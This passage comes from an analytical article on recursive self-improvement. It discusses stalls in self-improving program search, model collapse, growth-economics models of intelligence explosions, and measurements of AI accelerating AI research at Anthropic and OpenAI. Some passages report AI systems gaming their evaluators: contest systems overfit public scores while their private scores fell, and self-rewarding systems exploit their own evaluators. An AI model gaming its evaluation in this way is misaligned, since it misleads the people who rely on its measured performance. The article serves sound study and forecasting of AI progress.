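The most common change was to adjust numbers in the program. Changes to its structure or efficiency were rarer but more likely to raise the score. To see how much the later rounds had added, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with a standard method, using only 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best one from the full run. On one geometry problem, the search had reached a score of 0.521, while tuning reached 0.886.

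In the contests, the systems could see a public score, but the judges used a private set of tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the contests they were scored on, so their public scores rose while their private scores fell. On one contest, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and another lost 1,610, although both had improved their public scores.

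These runs were short and mostly used mid-range models, so they don't show where the best systems would stop improving. They do show that a search can stall for ordinary reasons. A system that keeps restoring deleted code needs a better memory of what it has tried, which is an engineering problem.

### Model collapse

The language model stays the same in all these searches. A system that retrains its model on the model's own output risks *model collapse*, in which each generation is a poorer copy of the one before.

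When a language model trains on text generated by its predecessor, rare things disappear first. A word that makes up one in a million words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million words, while a word ten times as common has a 0.005 percent chance. In an experiment that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024, a small language model trained this way got steadily worse over several generations, but much less so when each generation also trained on 10 percent of the original data.

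A simpler case shows why the mix matters. Suppose a model only has to estimate the average height of a population whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first generation learns from 100 real heights, so its estimate is typically off by 1 cm. Each generation then produces the heights that the next one learns from.

| What each later generation learns from | Typical error after 100 generations |
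|---|---|
| 100 heights from the previous model | 10 cm |
| 90 heights from the previous model and 10 new real ones | 2.3 cm |
| The original 100 heights and 100 from every earlier model | 1.3 cm |

In the first row, every generation adds a new error to the ones it inherits. In the second, the real heights pull the estimate back a little each time. In the third, no new real data arrives, but each new error counts for less because the old data accumulates. By the end, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is real. Zenil's theorem also allows the share of real data to shrink towards zero, if it shrinks slowly enough.

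The three methods prevent collapse, but none improves on the original error of 1 cm. A learner that kept all 1,090 real heights from the second row would be off by only about 0.3 cm.

Checking a model's answers can give the next model better examples to learn from than the last one produced on average. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its answers right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 2 percent of the wrong ones. About 99 percent of the accepted answers are then right. If a weaker judge accepts half the wrong answers, only 75 percent of the accepted answers are right. A judge that shares all the model's misconceptions accepts every wrong answer, so the share stays at 60 percent.

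Even a perfect checker does not preserve the variety of a model's solutions. If a model solves a problem by one valid method nine times out of ten and by another the tenth time, the checker accepts both, but the rarer method can still vanish by chance. The checker also can't supply a right answer that the model never produces. To prevent both problems, a system needs a source of new material, such as real data, harder problems or deliberate exploration like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

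### Gains and the strength of the evaluator

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process) and by who approves the changes. Nearly all the papers describe bounded self-refinement, in which an automatic signal drives the improvement and people check the outcome. Open-ended improvement without human review is very rare in the survey, so there is little evidence about how far it would get.

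The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top down to a model's unaided judgment of its own work, and finds larger demonstrated gains with higher-ranked evaluators. Training a model on its own answers works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check them, and works less well where it can't. Automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims fail when audited. Systems that reward themselves learn to exploit their own evaluators, as Eurisko's rule did.

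This finding comes from an overall reading of the literature, not a controlled comparison. Fields with strong evaluators also tend to have plenty of training data and quick, cheap experiments, which would help a system even without a strong evaluator. Three quarters of the papers were from 2026 and had hardly any citations yet, and the survey includes the most advanced work inside AI companies only if the companies publish it.

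### A limit of learning or a shortage of evaluators?

AM's failure looks less like a limit of learning now than it did in 1983. AM stalled when small changes to longer programs stopped being meaningful. Language models can make sensible changes to much longer programs, and AlphaEvolve evolves programs of up to hundreds of lines. The main difference is that language models propose better changes because they were trained on human code. That supports the claim that a system needs something from outside, but not the claim that all learners stop at AM's level.

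A lack of suitable evaluators explains some of the other stalls. The contest programs that overfitted were improving on a measure that differed from the real one, and for quantum programs, a proof checker allowed work on a range of problems that no test could check. But evaluators don't explain every stall. Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical problems had exact scores, and the searches still kept repeating themselves. AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small language model, even with the same evaluator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a newer model did not improve the starting agent but raised the evolved agent's score from 50 to nearly 60 percent, so the model and the code around it each limited what the other could do.

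Chen and colleagues point to another obstacle, choosing what deserves evaluation, which better checkers would not remove. A proof checker can confirm a theorem but cannot assess its importance. Lenat tried to automate this choice in AM, using rules of thumb for what is interesting, but he still had to judge the results. In AlphaEvolve and the quantum projects, people make the choice before the search begins.

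Researchers could show a real limit of learning only if a system stopped improving at the same level every time, even with an evaluator it can't exploit, a search that keeps a record of its failures, and successively better models. Nobody has yet reported this result, or the opposite one, in which a system keeps improving for years while people supply nothing but computing power.

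## When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Premise 4 is that a self-improving system gets outside help too slowly for runaway growth. Economists have a standard way to study this, because earlier technologies also helped to produce their own improvements. Whether such a feedback loop speeds up or fades depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how much harder it makes the next improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

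### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995. Applied to AI, it tracks the quality of software, A, meaning how much the software gets out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, a company needs half as many computers for the same result. Three things determine how fast A grows:

- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **λ** (lambda) is how much extra labour helps. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work.
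- **β** (beta) is how much harder improvements get. If β = 1, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once A has doubled.

In symbols, leaving out a constant that depends on the units,

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β).

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β). Every time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

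The table works this out for two pairs of values, if the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.5, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.41 times | 0.81 times |
| Second doubling | 17 months | 9.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4 years | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 23 years | 1.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 75 years | 4.7 years |
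| All doublings together | No limit | 5.3 years |

In the first case, each doubling of A doubles the number of AI researchers, but keeping up the pace would take four times as many, so progress slows. In the second, keeping up the pace takes only 1.62 times as many, so progress accelerates. Progress accelerates when λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. This ratio is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles once. It is 0.5 in the first case and 1.43 in the second.

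In the first case, growth becomes very slow but never stops. In the second, improvements get harder to find because β is above zero, yet progress still speeds up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as further improvements take more work. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore not enough to establish premise 4. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have estimated a model of this kind and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but β would have to exceed λ to rule one out.

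Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence, because A measures efficiency. An AI that could also make its successors more intelligent might progress faster than the model predicts.

### Why no real process completes the series

Taken literally, the second case makes A infinite after 5.3 years. But each doubling requires somebody or something to design, train and test a new system, and the thirtieth doubling would have to take about 21 hours and the fortieth less than three.

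*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the *generation time*. A can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds happen before that date. Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. If computers speed up their own development, the first doubling of their speed might take two years, the next one year, the next half a year and so on, for a total of four years. The generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. If rounds took 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the total time would grow without limit. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into a finite time, and A stays finite because each round adds a finite amount.

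Growth can still be fast if each doubling has a minimum length. Suppose each doubling in the second case requires a new model that takes at least a month to train and test. Doublings would reach that minimum after about five years, when A had grown about 4,000-fold. A would then double every month, growing about another 4,000-fold each year. Growth could be faster still if later rounds did more than double A. It would have to end eventually because every task needs some minimum amount of computing, but this argument doesn't show that it would end soon.

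### Do improvements get harder fast enough?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish go first, and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer hardware kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, doubling in capacity about every two years, but only because the industry made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with far more labour and money. Thorstad thinks claims of sustained explosive growth are extraordinary enough to need very strong evidence, and that their defenders have not supplied it.

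His examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but they don't show that it is above λ. The hardware example even suggests that it is below λ. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies capacity by about 3 million. If 18 times as much research was enough for that, each doubling needed only about 14 percent more research than the last. If each doubling of hardware capacity had also doubled the amount of research, as the AI model assumes, progress would have sped up.

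But faster chips don't design their successors unaided, and doubling capacity may not double insight. Thorstad raises a similar problem about measurement. If someone claims that AI became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, he asks what sense of "intelligence" makes this true and still supports predictions of an explosion.

Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* uses Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort to improve it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that resistance could rise with intelligence too. If both rise linearly, intelligence eventually grows by about the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The standard model gives the same result with λ =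 1 and β = 2.

To show that resistance does rise, Benthall considers four ways a system can get better at prediction. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't deliberately improve the assumptions it starts with, because anything it learns from evidence counts as data. Finally, it can use better data, which it has to collect from the world. An explosion would therefore require faster hardware and better data, and both might become harder to get.

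These limits may be far away, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Systems can also choose between starting assumptions by testing them on held-back data, as the postage program did with its squared term. Benthall would count that as learning from data, but a system can do it with data it already has. He admits his argument is not decisive.

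### Being good at a task and being good at improving

Even if improvements don't get much harder, the loop works only if better AI does more research. Walsh questions this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, arguing that being able to do a task differs from being able to get better at it. People find it much easier to improve at a particular task than to improve at learning. IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century. Greater speed isn't enough either, since a dog that thought faster still probably wouldn't play chess.

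In the growth model, Walsh's point means that L need not rise with A. If it doesn't, people still have to do all the research, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. This was a fair description of deep learning in 2016. AI systems have since become good at programming, which is a large part of AI research, so L now does rise with A. The strength of this link matters more than anything else in the model and is the hardest part to measure.

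### Experiments, computing power and data

AI researchers also have to wait for experiments. Suppose 80 percent of a project's time goes to thinking and programming and 20 percent to waiting for results. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster, and even if that work took no time at all, the project would go only 5 times faster.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for useful hypotheses among many useless ones. Intelligence helps them choose what to test but doesn't make the tests faster. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when a test took 1 unit, and in 902 units when a test took 100. An agent that chose well 90 percent of the time could be at most nine times as fast as one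 that chose well 10 percent of the time.

This second limit follows largely from the setup, in which an agent can at best choose well every time. A real researcher might also find a quicker test, run many tests at once or design one that answers several questions. Luuk acknowledges that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, but its experiments use a lot of computing power.

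Suppose research effort depends on both labour and computing power, with labour accounting for a third of it. Having eight times as many AI researchers with the same computing power then only doubles research effort, because the cube root of 8 is 2. In the model, this divides λ by three. In the second case, where β = 0.7, λ falls from 1 to 0.33, and each doubling takes 1.29 times as long as the last instead of 0.81 times. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes this kind of adjustment using estimates from AI companies, which lowers the returns to research effort about threefold, to below 1.

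The result depends on how well labour can replace computing power. If it hardly can, adding AI researchers soon achieves nothing. If labour is an easy replacement, perhaps because clever researchers learn as much from small experiments as from large ones, computing power is much less of a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily one replaces the other by fitting two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions produced conflicting results.

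A related worry is that many past improvements to algorithms helped mainly in large training runs. If so, AI researchers could invent better algorithms and still have to wait for more computers before the algorithms made much difference. In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have developed such algorithms because they expected more computing power every year. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed set of computers would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well at a small scale, as university researchers already do to some extent.

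Data could be another bottleneck, as Benthall predicted. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers, for example, whether AI would need millions of recordings of people doing every kind of job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop progress from accelerating.

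### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power did not grow, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its three links, and the loop sustains itself if that product is above 1.

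The first link is the return to research effort, the ratio λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff and the number of chips all roughly tripled each year.

The second link is how much a model's abilities improve with better algorithms. The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power gives a value of 6.5 for this link, meaning that doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds the same amount.

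The third link is how much each extra point adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence about this, but with the other two links at 1 and 6.5, each point would have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to keep the loop from fading.

They then make a rough comparison with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, which would give the loop a strength of about 0.56, too weak to sustain itself.

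A loop of this strength still amplifies growth that comes from outside it. For instance, if more people and chips alone would have raised efficiency by 10 percent a year, the loop would increase that rate to about 23 percent, with 56 percent of the total coming from the loop. Progress would fade if the outside growth stopped.

The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity, because labour is only part of research. But they cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of algorithmic progress are included. The table shows how changing one or two inputs affects the result.

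| Inputs | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would need to be |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain for all research, efficiency tripling each year | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| The same, but efficiency growing tenfold each year | 1.18 | Already strong enough |
| Fourfold gain for labour only, with labour a third of research | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| Twofold gain for labour only, with labour a third of research | 0.09 | 11 times |

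The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is probably rising. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, presented the paper for METR (2026) in July. They called the estimates "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

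### Naam's estimate and the replies

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and even stronger to run away. He credits the same economic model for his chart of the loop's strength, so the difference must come mainly from his inputs. The last two rows of the table give about the same range, so fairly ordinary assumptions can produce it, although Naam may have used different ones.

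Besides OpenAI's data on its own researchers, Naam points out that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more money and computing power, which is premise 4 in its plainest form. But Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, replied to several such objections in November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He argues that results in AI research are easy to check, as they are in mathematics, where AI improved very quickly. For example, a program can measure how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. He also answers the argument from data. He and a student compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more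 of the progress in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) than better designs did. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better artificial text, which is work that AI researchers do, so AI that can do their job could do it too.

One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part is defining a measure that a system can't game. The same shortage of good evaluators limited many of the self-improving systems built so far. Patel answers that a real advance shows up on many measures at once, just as the transformer, which researchers designed for translation, also worked for images. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure. They think progress could accelerate in a narrow set of abilities, such as optimising algorithms, while broader abilities improve slowly because they depend on scarce data.

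Having more AI researchers may also help less than Patel expects. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that as a company uses more agents and computing power on a problem, the agents will repeat more of each other's work. In the model, this means a low λ. The article predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

### Unbounded complexity as a rising β

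The argument from unbounded complexity is that there are always harder tasks, and that a self-improving system must eventually meet some that are too hard for it. In the growth model, this increasing difficulty makes β larger but does not cap A. If each improvement requires solving a harder problem than the last, the same amount of research produces less progress, but still some.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy applies this to Good's argument. In chess, each increase in computing power adds less skill than the one before, and the post calls a similar pattern in machine design very plausible. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows barely faster than linearly. This would seriously weaken Good's claim that an explosion must follow, but growth would still have no upper limit.

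β also doesn't have to stay the same. Suppose it starts at 0.7, with λ = 1, and rises by 0.05 with every doubling. Successive doublings then take 12 months, 9.7 months, 8.2 months and so on, down to 5.8 months for the seventh and eighth. By then β has reached λ, and from the ninth doubling onwards progress slows down. The fourteenth takes 12 months again. But by the time it starts, about eight years after the beginning, A has grown 8,000-fold.

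Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a *growth spurt*, and describe another way it could happen. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can at most double, because the other process still uses as much computing power as before. Progress would then stall until AI or people could improve the second process as well.

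A growth spurt could carry AI past the human level or end well short of it. The model can't predict which, because A measures how efficiently software uses computers, and the equations don't specify what value of A corresponds to human-level AI.

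## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

At the end of 2025, the available measurements seemed to favour premise 4. El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed the accelerating self-redesign Good described sixty years earlier. According to El Louadi, people had devised every major advance in AI architecture since 2023, and self-improvement experiments had made modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off.

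El Louadi supported the argument with two graphs. One shows *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falling smoothly since 2012 with no sign of acceleration. El Louadi calculated this line rather than measuring it, by combining the growth of computing power with a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the computing power used to train it. The formula gives a smooth curve, so the graph would have looked the same even if AI had begun to speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

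The other graph shows annual spending on AI research and development rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Over the same period, yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100, so the smaller gains are poor evidence that research was becoming less productive.

Better data appeared in 2026, when AI companies published more figures about their own research and Anthropic let outsiders examine it.

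### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021 to 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds, while engineers direct and review the work. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody has audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

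Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents have still more than doubled what a researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For example, suppose research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, and only the amount of code changes. Eight times as much code then raises output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

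In an Anthropic staff survey in February 2026, the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The survey that found a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview came later. Todd is sceptical of such self-reports because software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the fourfold gain was really about 1.6 times. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

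A more reliable method is to time developers on some tasks with AI and on others without it. METR ran such a study, but reported in February (METR, 2026) that more and more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These are probably the people AI helps most, so the study likely underestimates the speed-up. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

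### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

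METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval applies to only one way of analysing the data. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other choices, and the figure was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR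 would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

Progress could also have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Taken literally, that estimate implies that Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, and that AI raises this rate by about 60 percent.

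These numbers are consistent with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in the report that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

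METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". So El Louadi's observation that people make the major advances still seems to have been roughly right in October 2026.

Outsiders can't check METR's central conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

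The redactions matter most for premise 4, because they cover the evidence on what might slow the process down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, outside inputs are not yet arriving too slowly, but readers cannot check METR's finding against the redacted evidence.

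### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. Computing power is not growing any faster than before, so algorithms have to make up the difference. If each had contributed half of the progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
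2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, which makes it 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes a larger gain still, perhaps about 10 times.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, surprisingly close to this result. The agreement is weak support because such reports have been unreliable and squaring an uncertain number makes it much more uncertain. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first two steps give a gain of about 3-fold.

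### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports measured losses for the company's models. El Louadi's graph had no such measurements. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0. *Perplexity* expresses loss on another scale. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, because the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

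OpenAI measured its models' loss after pretraining on some of its own code, which it had held out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results, which go back to GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

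Scaling laws suggest that the loss should have fallen more slowly every year if computing power had grown at a steady rate and nothing else had changed. Under a typical scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed percentage of the loss that training could still remove. If that percentage is 10 and the removable loss starts at 1, it falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each step removes less than the one before.

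AI's help might explain why research became faster, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation that doesn't require it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all those improvements together and scale up quickly with computing power it already had.

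It would also make the sevenfold figure misleading, because the slow years before 2026 would be the unusual ones. The average over all four years, with three and a quarter at the old rate and nine months at the new one, is about 0.047 a year, only about twice the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining.

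The measurement may also have problems. OpenAI used only a small amount of test data, and with GPT-4o it changed its *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden some of the earlier progress if OpenAI didn't correct for it. But the change happened in 2024, so it can't alone have produced a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it.

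Even if a break in loss is real, ability may not have changed by the same amount. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about 52 percent as fast as the best scores for such models overall. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while two indices of capability do not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. The break is therefore good evidence that pretraining has improved faster,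 but not that AI as a whole is progressing seven times as fast.

### A jump, a faster rate or a rising rate

These measurements leave open whether progress jumped once and returned to its old rate, settled at a faster rate, or will keep accelerating. Runaway growth requires continued acceleration.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year. The earlier trend must then have been about 15. The table continues each possibility from there, assuming for the last row that the rate goes on rising 1.9-fold every year.

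| | Points gained in the year to October 2026 | In the year to October 2027 | In the year to October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 29 | 15 | 15 |
| Steady faster rate | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Rising rate | 29 | 55 | 105 |

One year's total isn't enough to distinguish between the rows, although the scores of individual models within the year help a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Todd had suggested that such a jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. But METR's data also include unreleased models, which don't fit a jump alone. By dprkay's analysis, a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits well. This would combine the first two possibilities, with a smaller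 lasting acceleration than METR's 1.9.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration across the whole field. It compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, by fitting each to earlier results and checking how well it predicts later ones. It uses four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

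The first three had clearly accelerated. Separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted them best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. But several curves that kept getting steeper did almost as well on individual measures, so the test favours a faster but steady rate of improvement without ruling out one that keeps rising.

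WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and the acceleration may be weaker elsewhere.

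The speed-up that Epoch AI found began in 2024, before AI agents were good enough to do much research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, uses this timing to question METR's attribution. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Neither company has yet had a second speed-up. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from the same training method a year later. If so, AI's help with research explains much less than 80 percent of the change.

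The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since a company that is catching up speeds up more than the field as a whole. METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed at first, but claims that AI is mostly responsible for keeping the pace high now. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for believing this from the public report.

Some forecasters already expect a rising rate. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress down. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave only even odds of this before 2029. They also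 give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so they are not independent support for that estimate.

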